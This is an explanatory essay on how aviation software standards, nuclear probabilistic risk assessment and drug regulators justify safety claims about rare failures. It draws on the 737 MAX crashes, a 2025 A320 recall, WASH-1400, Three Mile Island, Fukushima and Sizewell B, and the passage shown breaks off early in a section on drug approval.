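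Rushby (2015) goes further in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, writing that no serious incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements for it. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, and more than 100 people were hurt. According to the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, Australian investigators attributed this partly to a design limitation in the flight-control computers' software. Whether the incident counts against DO-178 depends on whether one blames the program or the design it implemented.

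Even a hundred million flight hours without a software-caused crash would not show that the software meets the official target. By the rule of three, that record would put the rate below about three crashes per 100 million hours, a limit thirty times higher than the target. A good record also does not show whether the objectives made the software safe, because nearly every airliner program goes through the same process, which leaves no comparison group. The record may instead be due to experienced engineers, backup systems and pilots who cope when something goes wrong.

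Critics have long made this point. Jackson complained that MC/DC is extremely costly and that studies had not yet confirmed its benefits. In a 2005 message that Brosgol and Comar reproduce, the software engineer Martyn Thomas argued that the link between how people develop a system and how it behaves is "simply too weak" to justify confidence in its safety. He wanted mathematical arguments about the finished product. Holloway thinks the record is good but concedes that nobody can easily predict whether the method will keep working without knowing why it has worked so far.

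The committee that revised the standard made only small changes anyway. According to Brosgol and Comar, it reasoned that DO-178B worked and that experience with safety cases, the main alternative, had been mixed. Developers who write safety cases tend to consider hazards one at a time, while most accidents come from a combination of factors. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the method, but it does not explain how the method could justify belief in a failure rate that nobody can observe.

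### Betting on perfection

One answer is that the objectives provide evidence about whether a program contains any dangerous error. An assessor who reviews requirements, traces code and checks tests may learn a good deal about that, but very little about whether the program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. A program with no such error will never fail dangerously, however long it flies. Littlewood, Rushby and others have therefore proposed that assessors estimate a "probability of perfection", where "perfect" means free of errors that could cause the failure in question.

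Suppose that the development evidence makes an assessor 90% sure that a program is perfect. The program then flies for some period without a dangerous failure. How likely is one in the next period of the same length? Let $s$ be the chance that an imperfect program would have survived the first period. By Bayes' rule the answer is

$$\frac{0.1 \times s(1-s)}{0.9 + 0.1 \times s}$$

This is at most about 2.6% for any value of $s$, because a very bad program would almost certainly have failed already and a slightly bad one would probably survive the next period too. The assessor can be at least 97% confident of another clean period, while the observer with no prior belief, from the discussion of testing, could be only 50% confident. The chance of failure is at most about 7% for a period ten times as long as the first, and it can't exceed the original 10% for a period of any length.

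This helps explain why airlines start with a few aircraft of a new type. Each year without a failure gives some reason to fly more of them the next. The case for safety is weakest at the start, when there is no service record to reduce the assessor's doubt. Bishop and colleagues show that an expert who is 99% sure a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000 must, in the worst case, assume a 1% chance of failure on the next demand, because the remaining 1% of the expert's belief could be that the system always fails. Extensive failure-free operation reduces that worst-case probability.

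The idea also helps with backup systems. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a complex main channel with a much simpler second channel that can bring the system to a safe state. Say that the main channel fails dangerously on one demand in 1,000 and that there is one chance in 1,000 that the simple channel is imperfect. An assessor may multiply these figures, unlike the failure rates of two ordinary programs. The result is one in a million. But a misunderstanding of the requirements could defeat both channels at once. With one chance in 100,000 for such a shared cause, the total is

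$$10^{-5} + (1-10^{-5}) \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 1.1 in 100,000. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

This only partly answers the critics. It explains how evidence about development could, in principle, support a claim about very rare failures, but it does not supply the 90%. Nobody can count how many past programs were perfect, because a program with an error that takes a century to appear looks the same as one with no errors. A program that perfectly implements the wrong requirements will also still fail in service.

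### Slow change and long service

The sociologist John Downer explains the good record differently. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable but argues that tests and calculations could never have established this in advance. Every test relies on assumptions about which features of the real world matter. Some of those assumptions will be wrong in ways nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and engineers discover the errors when something breaks.

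On this account, airliners became reliable because manufacturers kept building much the same aircraft. They changed designs in small steps, flew them in large numbers, investigated every serious accident and corrected what they found. After several decades, few surprises remained. Downer thinks the formal assessments get credit for reliability that came from design restraint and experience. An old design's record is good evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two are alike, so a manufacturer that makes a radical change loses much of that evidence.

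Downer's explanation covers something DO-178C leaves obscure: how anyone knows that the assumptions behind the requirements are true. It also agrees with the calculation above, since service hours without failure turn a hopeful belief in perfection into a well-supported one. But it fits software less well than metal. When Airbus introduced the A320 in 1988, passing the pilot's commands through computers was a large step for an airliner. The A320 had several fatal crashes in its first years. In two of them, at Bangalore in 1990 and near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew was flying in an automatic mode that did not suit the approach. Downer would expect roughly this of a novel design. However, the flight-control programs themselves did not cause fatal crashes, although they had little service history, and careful development is the obvious candidate explanation.

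The two explanations are hard to separate because the industry has hardly ever relied on careful development or flight experience without the other. No airline has flown a large fleet on carelessly written software and relied on experience to correct it. Manufacturers also reuse old code and requirements, so a program that meets the objectives usually derives from earlier programs that have flown for many years.

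### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness that both explanations share. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft in service since the 1960s. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier versions, which changed how it handled when the nose was very high. Boeing compensated with MCAS, a function that automatically moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

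MCAS used one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and on both flights that sensor read far too high. The reading indicated that the nose was too high, so the software pushed it down. When the pilots corrected this, the software waited a few seconds and pushed the nose down again, more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight. This behavior met the software's requirements, so a team could have traced every line of the code to a requirement and run every MC/DC test without finding a fault.

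The mistakes were in the earlier steps. Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds, as they would to other faults that move the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the false warnings that a bad sensor would also set off. The real crews had to deal with several alarms at once, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

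If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have forbidden MCAS from depending on one sensor. During development, Boeing also increased MCAS's largest single movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to low speeds, but did not reconsider the hazard thoroughly enough.

Assumptions about pilots are a general weakness of the method. The FAA circular, revised since the crashes, says that putting a number on the probability of crew error is not currently feasible. The safety analysis may treat the crew's action as successful if specialists judge that the crew will recognise the fault and that the necessary action will not overload them. The 2024 text asks for more care in this judgement, with simulator or flight tests in complicated cases, but the grade of a failure can still depend on what the specialists judge.

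The case is awkward for Downer's account because the 737 was as good an example of slow change as any, and Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to it. Incremental change protects passengers only if engineers can tell which changes are small. Learning from accidents also failed. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The revised MCAS, in service since late 2020, compares both sensors and acts only once for each event.

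### Who does the checking

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine everything itself, so it authorises people outside the agency to make many of its findings, as US law allows. For software, Brosgol and Comar mention that an individual called a designated engineering representative assesses whether the developer has complied with DO-178. Since 2009 Boeing has held a broader authorisation, under which it runs an organisation of its own employees who act for the FAA.

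A good argument for this arrangement is that the people who best understand flight-control systems are mostly those who build them, so an agency that used only its own staff would often have less expert reviewers. Downer observed in an earlier paper, *Trust and Technology* (2010), that regulators in this position end up judging the engineers more than the aircraft, because they can assess the engineers' competence and honesty better than they can assess the technology.

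That approach needs engineers who are free to object. A 2020 US House committee report on the MAX cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that limits delegation. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind findings about a critical design feature before it can leave those findings to the manufacturer.

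It is less clear that an undelegated review would have prevented the crashes. An FAA engineer who received the same documents would have read that the failure was major and that pilots would handle it. How much a separate reviewer helps depends on whether that person has the time and standing to ask where the assumption came from. DO-178C's independence rules do not help here because they cover only checks of the software against its requirements, which can themselves be wrong about real-world conditions.

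### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident records. The French investigation bureau BEA reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the event lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer to another.

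Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The European and US authorities issued emergency orders the same day, and airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. For most aircraft this meant reinstalling the previous software version, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour, or $255, for each of about 550 aircraft on the US register.

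The worst case described in that directive is an elevator movement that breaks the aircraft's structure and prevents continued safe flight and landing. Under the FAA's definitions, this is a catastrophic failure condition, which calls for level A. According to EASA, the European agency, a software update introduced the weakness.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how software can make a computer vulnerable to radiation. A single particle can flip one bit in a memory or processor. Airliners do not carry radiation-proof chips, which are slower, heavier and need more power. Instead, several channels can make the same calculation, so that the majority result overrides a wrong one. A program can also keep three copies of important data and repair a damaged copy from the other two. Daniels and his colleagues did this for the landing gear of the Airbus A380.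 Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, suspects that the A320 update added a function without enough of this protection, but he says this is a guess.

The official explanation remains tentative. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the computer's malfunction a possible contributing factor. SIDC notes that no solar particle storm was in progress at the time and that most experts think a cosmic ray from further away was more likely. US investigators had not published their conclusions by May 2026. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the developers had the wrong requirement, missed an objective, or met every objective and still left the gap.

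Certification did let through a version of the software with a potentially catastrophic weakness, in one of the most widely flown aircraft in the world, made by a company with almost four decades of experience with such systems. In the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), Ladkin found it astonishing that the developers had got the software right, kept developing it and then got it wrong. This is less surprising on Downer's view, or on the perfection argument, because the update, however small it looked, lacked the older version's service record. Fortunately, the remaining protections limited the loss of height to 100 feet, the authorities acted after a single incident without deaths, and airlines had an earlier version to return to.

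## How do nuclear regulators put numbers on accidents that have hardly ever happened?

Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a mistake like the one in the A320 update has a fair chance of causing a minor incident before it causes a crash. Nuclear regulators have much less experience to draw on. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of a little over 20,000 years, and only a handful have suffered serious fuel damage. Analysts therefore use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to work out the rate of such accidents from smaller events that happen often enough to count, such as a pump failing to start. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reduces it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

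### From a power cut to a damaged core

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. Pumps have to carry that heat away for days, and most of them need electricity, so a failure of the outside grid is one of the first things an analyst considers.

A grid failure is an initiating event, a disturbance that requires the plant's safety systems to respond. Analysts list as many of these events as possible, including broken pipes, stuck valves, fires and earthquakes, and estimate how often each will occur.

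For each initiating event, the analyst then draws an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. After a grid failure, the first branch might be whether the backup generators supply power, and the second whether the crew restores the grid before the fuel overheats. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch on that path.

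The branch probabilities come from fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. For example, backup power is lost if generators 1 and 2 both fail. Generator 1 fails if it does not start, runs out of fuel, or is out of service for repair. The analyst keeps breaking down causes until there are failure data for each one.

Suppose the grid fails once in 100 years, and each of two generators fails on 2% of the occasions when the plant needs it. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power with a frequency of

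$$0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$$

or four in a million per year. If the crew then restores power in time on nine occasions out of ten, this sequence damages the core 0.4 times in a million years. Adding up all the sequences that end in serious fuel damage gives the core damage frequency. Some assessments go on to calculate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

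### Failures with a shared cause

The figure of four in a million is almost certainly too low, because a single cause can disable both generators. The same mechanic may have serviced both, or both may have taken fuel from one contaminated tank. Such common-cause failures are the hardware counterpart of the dependence between separately written programs.

A simple way to include it is to assume that some fraction $\beta$ of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both. With a failure probability $q$ of 2% and a tenth of failures shared, the frequency of losing all power becomes

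$$0.01 \times \left[\beta q + (1-\beta)^2 q^2\right] = 0.01 \times \left[0.002 + 0.018^2\right] \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 23 in a million, nearly six times the first answer. Shared causes account for 20 of the 23. A third generator of the same kind would have cut the independent figure by a factor of 50, but if the shared causes disable all three machines, it only brings the total down from 23 to 20. The plant would gain more from a backup of a different design in a different building.

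In 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, had a contractor estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident. Bartel reports that the estimates ranged from one in a hundred million per year to one in ten million billion. At the lower rate, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The commission recognised that these numbers were impossible and attributed much of the error to common-cause failures.

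### Where the failure rates come from

Analysts have good data on some parts. Plants regularly start their backup generators to test them, for example, and a few hundred starts are enough to estimate a failure rate of 2%. Other parts hardly ever fail, or matter only in conditions no plant has experienced. For these, analysts use records from other industries or ask experts for an estimate.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They found that its analysts had sometimes derived a probability distribution from only a few data points. For example, to estimate how long valves would keep working during a fire, the analysts assumed an exponential distribution based on a single observed failure time. Lewis and colleagues accepted using a weak number when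 no better one was available, provided analysts carried its uncertainty through to the final result.

Analysts also have to estimate the probability of operator error, because leaving it out makes the calculated risk too low. An operator can misread a gauge, skip a step or close the wrong valve, and the chance of this depends on training, stress and the layout of the control room. Operators also rescue plants in ways that no procedure describes. Analysts found these rescues even harder to quantify, but leaving them out makes the calculated risk too high.

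To express uncertainty, analysts give each input a range instead of a single value. A computer then draws a value for every input, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. In the generator example, if the shared fraction is between 5% and 20%, the calculated frequency ranges from 14 to 43 in a million.

Analysts often describe such ranges with a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. Its mean is 1.6 times its median if the 95th percentile is five times the median, and more than five times its median if the 95th percentile is twenty times the median. So an analyst who understates the uncertainty also understates the average risk, even if the median is right.

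### The Reactor Safety Study

Before PRA, American regulators relied on a list of "credible" accidents that designers had to show a plant would survive. Engineers used their judgement to decide what belonged on the list, which included a loss of outside power but not a meteor strike. In the late 1940s, when engineers were even less sure of themselves, the government's safety advisers preferred to keep reactors far from the public. Their formula set the minimum distance in miles at one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. That meant five miles for an early plutonium reactor and would mean about 17 for a large modern power reactor.

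The push for probabilities came largely from politics. An official study in 1957 had estimated frightening consequences for a worst-case accident but could not estimate how likely one was, and some of the experts consulted refused to give any number. A 1965 update estimated worse consequences because reactors had grown larger, and the Atomic Energy Commission did not publish it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study.

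The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. A team of more than 50 people under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, spent three years applying event trees and fault trees to two reactors. They estimated the frequency of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, give or take a factor of five. This was higher than many engineers had expected, but the team concluded that most meltdowns would do less harm than the earlier studies had suggested.

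The study's ranking of accidents has held up better than its headline number. It found that small leaks, operator errors and a total loss of electrical power contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, which designers had concentrated on. The NRC did not issue a rule on total loss of power until 1988.

The public summary conveyed much less uncertainty than the calculations. Even before the final version appeared, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Unlike poker odds, which are known exactly, the odds of a meltdown were not known even to within a factor of five.

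### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. They called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. But they could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, and they judged its error bounds "greatly understated". The analysts had extended results from two reactors to about 98 others without allowing for the differences between them. They had also treated common-cause failures inadequately and dismissed fires and earthquakes too readily.

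One of the statistical shortcuts dealt with common causes. In the generator example, the chance that both machines fail is between 1 in 2,500, if they are independent, and 1 in 50, if they always fail together. The study's "square-root bounding model" took the geometric mean of two such limits, which here is about 1 in 350. Multiplying that by the frequency of grid failures gives about 28 in a million per year. This happens to be close to the earlier figure of 23, but the choice of midpoint wasn't based on any evidence about generators.

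Nobody can list every accident sequence, so the reviewers also discussed whether the missing ones could double the study's total. No sequence that important had come to light in the three years since the study, though some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would. The physicist Frank von Hippel was more skeptical than the other six. He doubted that analysts could show with high confidence that the meltdown frequency of such a complex plant was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. At the time, that limit was less than a hundred times the study's figure.

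The nuclear industry thought this criticism was too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* conceded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, but estimated that the study's average risk was about 12 times too high. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk figures.

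On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its normal cooling pumps stopped, and a maintenance mistake kept the backup pumps from helping. A relief valve then opened and stuck, and cooling water escaped through it while an indicator in the control room showed it shut. The operators misunderstood the situation and turned off pumps they needed. The study had ranked this category of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as important. The containment building held back nearly all the radioactive material, as the study had predicted for many such accidents.

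In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, agency historian Thomas Wellock writes that the Three Mile Island accident, which destroyed a reactor, restored the report's standing. Investigators called for more use of risk assessment, and regulators, who had just backed away from it, began using it again.

However, the accident at Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of accidents more than its estimate of how often meltdowns happen. American power reactors had accumulated roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At the study's rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 2.5%. If the true rate was 12 times lower, as the industry's review suggested, the chance was about 0.2%. The study also had not identified the exact sequence of events in the accident, and neither of the two reactors it analyzed was the same make as the one at Three Mile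 Island.

### From safety goals to limits on changes

A regulator must decide how much risk to accept before a calculated accident frequency is of much use. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for people living near a nuclear plant. Their risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At the time, about one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year and about one in 500 died of cancer, so the limits came to about one in two million per year for prompt death and one in 500,000 for cancer.

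To check a plant against these goals directly, an analyst would have to model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation on the body. NRC staff usually stop the analysis earlier. They use the frequency of core damage as a proxy for the risk of cancer, and the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can take protective action, as a proxy for the risk of prompt death. The usual benchmarks are one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release.

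In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that its staff should use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement the older engineering rules. It published a guide for putting this into practice in 1998. The 2018 version, *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, applies when an owner wants to change part of the basis for a plant's licence, such as how long a generator may be out of service.

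| Calculated increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the total is below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release are ten times lower. The NRC also tracks the combined effect of successive changes, so that an owner cannot make a large increase in risk through small steps.

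In the generator example, the assumption about shared failures can change what an owner has to show. Suppose the owner wants to service the generators less often, which would raise each one's failure probability from 2% to 2.2%. Suppose also that every total loss of power counts as core damage. If the generators fail independently, the core damage frequency rises by 0.8 in a million, which puts the request in the most lenient row of the table. If a tenth of failures are shared, it rises by 2.7 in a million, and the owner has to show that the plant's total core damage frequency is acceptable.

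The NRC knows that its figures are not precise enough for a strict cut-off, and the guide describes the boundaries between the rows as "intentionally blurry". A request close to a boundary gets a more intensive review. Officials can therefore use judgement, which is sensible given the uncertainty, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a decision was based on the number or on judgement.

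In 1990, the NRC set three goals for new reactor designs. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, a large release should occur less than once in a million reactor-years, and the containment should fail in fewer than one in ten core damage accidents. A design that barely met the first and third goals could have a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the second allows.

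### How the record compares with the calculations

Most people would count three severe accidents at power plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the accidents destroyed five cores. Over 20,000 reactor-years, that is one accident per 6,700 or so reactor-years, or one destroyed core per 4,000.

Core damage frequency is a figure for one reactor, so the average rate should include all five meltdowns. But one wave caused the three at Fukushima, so they count as a single accident when testing whether the record is just bad luck. That leaves three independent accidents. The table shows how likely the world was to see at least that many if various calculated frequencies had been correct for every reactor.

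| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is therefore consistent with the NRC's benchmark but fits the 1975 figure slightly less well. It rules out an average of one in 100,000 across all reactors to date, although designers have calculated frequencies at least that low for many recent plants.

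Defenders of the newer figures can reasonably reply that Chernobyl is weak evidence about American plants, because it was a Soviet design that could become unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment building. They can also argue that operators corrected many weaknesses after each accident, and that a new plant should be safer than the average of the past 60 years. Critics can answer that leaving out accidents whose causes have since been fixed will make any industry look safe. They can also add cases to the count, such as the partial melting of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

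Counting only American plants avoids most of these arguments but leaves too little data. One accident in about 5,000 reactor-years is compatible, at 90% confidence, with any rate from one in 1,000 reactor-years to one in 100,000. That range includes the predictions of both optimists and pessimists. If the newest designs are as safe as their calculations indicate, reactors will not accumulate enough operating experience to confirm it within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

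### Fukushima and the missing hazard

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the backup generators started, as the designers intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site and disabled most of the generators, along with switchboards, batteries and the seawater pumps that carried away the reactors' heat. Over the next few days, three reactor cores melted.

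Total loss of power was one of the best-known sequences in PRA, and the Reactor Safety Study had identified it as important 36 years earlier. The mistake was about how often something would cause it. TEPCO, the plant's owner, had prepared for waves of about six metres. Its risk assessments concentrated on failures inside the plant and left out tsunamis. Geologists had found deposits from a huge tsunami that struck the coast further north in 869. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the company asked for more research and built no new defences in the meantime.

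Adding such a wave to the worked example shows how much an omission can matter. If a flood cuts off the grid and disables both generators once in 1,000 years, it contributes 1,000 in a million per year, more than 40 times as much as all the other ways of losing power in the example combined. Even if the flood happens only once in 10,000 years, it contributes 100 in a million, and better data on the generators would hardly affect the total.

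Fukushima is stronger evidence against a PRA that leaves out a major hazard than against PRA itself. Analysts know how to include floods and earthquakes, and American studies had done so for decades. But a few centuries of records are little guide to the worst flood in 10,000 years, so the frequencies of the largest hazards tend to be the least certain. The NRC guide allows an owner to treat a hazard qualitatively if it would not affect the decision. Showing that requires at least a rough estimate of the hazard's size, and TEPCO had shown how easily a company can get that estimate wrong or decline to act on it.

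In the United States, engineering inspection caught a similar problem in time. The NRC criticised the flood protection at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska in 2010, and the owner improved it before the Missouri River surrounded the plant in the summer of 2011.

### Ranking weaknesses and keeping several safeguards

Many engineers defend PRA as a way to find the weakest points in a plant, without defending its totals. A ranking of those points can be right even if every frequency in it is off by a factor of three. In the generator example, the total ranged from 14 to 43 in a million as the shared fraction went from 5% to 20%, but shared causes accounted for at least 73% of the total throughout. An engineer with money for one improvement would therefore know to address shared causes, even without knowing the total risk. Lewis and colleagues took much the same view in 1978, advising the NRC to use fault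 trees widely but to avoid absolute probabilities for systems with poor data.

This defence is persuasive for the hazards on the list, but TEPCO's assessments could not have ranked the tsunami because they left it out. Regulators also use the totals. The NRC guide sets limits on core damage frequency, and regulators who compare the total with a threshold of one in 10,000 are using it as more than an aid to ranking.

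The NRC relies on defence in depth to cover what the calculation misses. The guide names four layers: a plant sturdy enough to avoid most disturbances, systems that keep a disturbance from damaging the core, a containment that holds radioactive material if the core is damaged, and measures, such as evacuation, that protect the public from a release. An owner who proposes a change has to show that it leaves a reasonable balance between these layers, and cannot rely on a favourable PRA result alone. The stated reason is that unforeseen failures appear in neither the PRA nor the traditional engineering analysis.

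The guide also bars an owner from offsetting a higher risk from fairly common events, such as a leaking steam generator tube, by reducing the risk from a rare earthquake, even if the total goes down. This makes sense if the earthquake figure is much less certain, because the calculated reduction might not be real and the trade would then leave the plant less safe.

Safety layers protect against unknown hazards only if one event cannot defeat several of them. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami disabled most of the cooling systems at once, and the earthquake and flooding made it much harder to manage the release and evacuate people. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived because it differed from the others in both design and location. It supplied reactors 5 and 6, whose cores stayed intact. Reactor 4 also avoided a meltdown, because it had no fuel in its core.

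### Computer-based protection at Sizewell B

Software is hard to fit into a fault tree because the tree needs a probability for every event at the bottom. American aviation authorities leave programming errors out of their calculations. British nuclear assessors had to estimate a probability of software failure when the Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, became the first in the country to rely on computers for emergency shutdown.

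*Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes a primary protection system with four channels, any two of which can shut the reactor down. The system fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel failed independently once in 1,000 demands, the system would fail about four times in a billion demands. But the four channels run much the same software, so a programming error could disable them all at once.

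The assessors therefore limited the reliability that the plant's owner could claim. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) explains that the rate analysts assigned to common-cause failures set this limit, and that the equipment's random failure rates did not affect it. British practice generally allowed no claim better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single system that depended on software, and an international nuclear standard later suggested a similar limit.

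By the rule of three, testers can support a claim of at most one failure per 10,000 demands by running 30,000 realistic demands with no failures. That is a large test programme, but a feasible one for a system that rarely has to act.

The cap meant that the plant needed a second system. If faults that need a shutdown occur once a year, and the computers fail to act on one in 10,000 of them, the reactor goes unprotected 100 times in a million years. That alone would reach the NRC's benchmark for core damage. In 1991 a minister told the UK Parliament that the second system would not be computer-based, and that inspectors would not let the owner operate the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case.

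If the second system fails on one demand in 1,000, independently of the first, the two fail together once in ten million demands. This multiplication is more defensible than it would be for two programs, although a wrong assumption about the reactor could still make both systems fail. British regulators still use this approach. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, it found significant shortfalls in the evidence about how developers had built the main computer platform. It accepted that a hardware-based secondary system provided adequate diversity.

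The cap is a cautious convention rather than an estimate of how often the software fails, but most other inputs to a PRA are best estimates. This is a problem for anyone who uses PRA to rank weaknesses. A research report for ONR warns that software failures can artificially dominate the results because analysts have no guidance on producing a best estimate for them. An owner who took the ranking literally might spend money on software that was already better than its assigned figure. Leaving software out instead would hide the risk completely.

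### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

American regulators are now giving PRA more weight. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations. Part 53, the first new licensing route in decades, took effect on 29 April 2026. It is optional and had been in preparation for years under an earlier law. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), it prescribes less than the older routes and suits designs not cooled by ordinary water.

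Under the older licensing routes, PRA mostly supplements fixed engineering requirements. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that under Part 53 it becomes central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and how a plant plans for emergencies. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and the levels they intend to meet. This is partly necessary because "core damage" has no obvious meaning for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. Defence in depth is still required. In August 2026 the NRC published draft guidance on acceptable measures, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

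The changes proposed for existing plants could matter more. The NRC proposed eight rules in July and August 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. One proposal would drop a principle used for 50 years to minimise people's exposure to radiation, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026).

Another, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners use calculated risk to show that some changes to a plant are too small to need prior approval. Owners could do this only if the NRC had already accepted their PRA for another purpose and the change preserved defence in depth and safety margins. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save itself and the industry $1.86 billion.

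The proposal is reasonable in some respects, since existing plants have decades of failure data and inspectors who spend less time on trivial changes have more for important ones. But as in the generator example, an assumption about shared causes can move a change from one category to another, and the owner would often be the first to judge the result.

The same proposal would let owners change some of their safety calculation methods without a new review, if the NRC has approved their programme for checking models. The agency would then look more closely at how a company establishes that its models are credible than at each model. Aviation authorities similarly judge software by how engineers developed it. The NRC argues that the change would particularly help developers of new types of reactor, who often lack extensive experimental data when they apply for a licence and could update their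 methods once the reactors are operating. Because of this lack of data, the first risk figures for these reactors will depend heavily on borrowed failure rates and expert judgement.

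## How do drug agencies approve medicines whose effects they cannot predict?

Drug agencies have to learn what a medicine does from the people who take it, first in trials and then after sales begin, because nobody understands the human body well enough to calculate the effects in advance. Nuclear analysts can calculate a risk for a reactor that has never run because they know how its pumps, pipes and valves fit together.

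### Approval without an explanation

US law requires evidence that a drug has the effect its maker claims, but not an explanation of how it produces that effect. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of how it works. A trial can provide this evidence by assigning the drug at random and comparing outcomes. If the patients who took the drug did clearly better, the drug is the likely cause, even if its mechanism is unknown.

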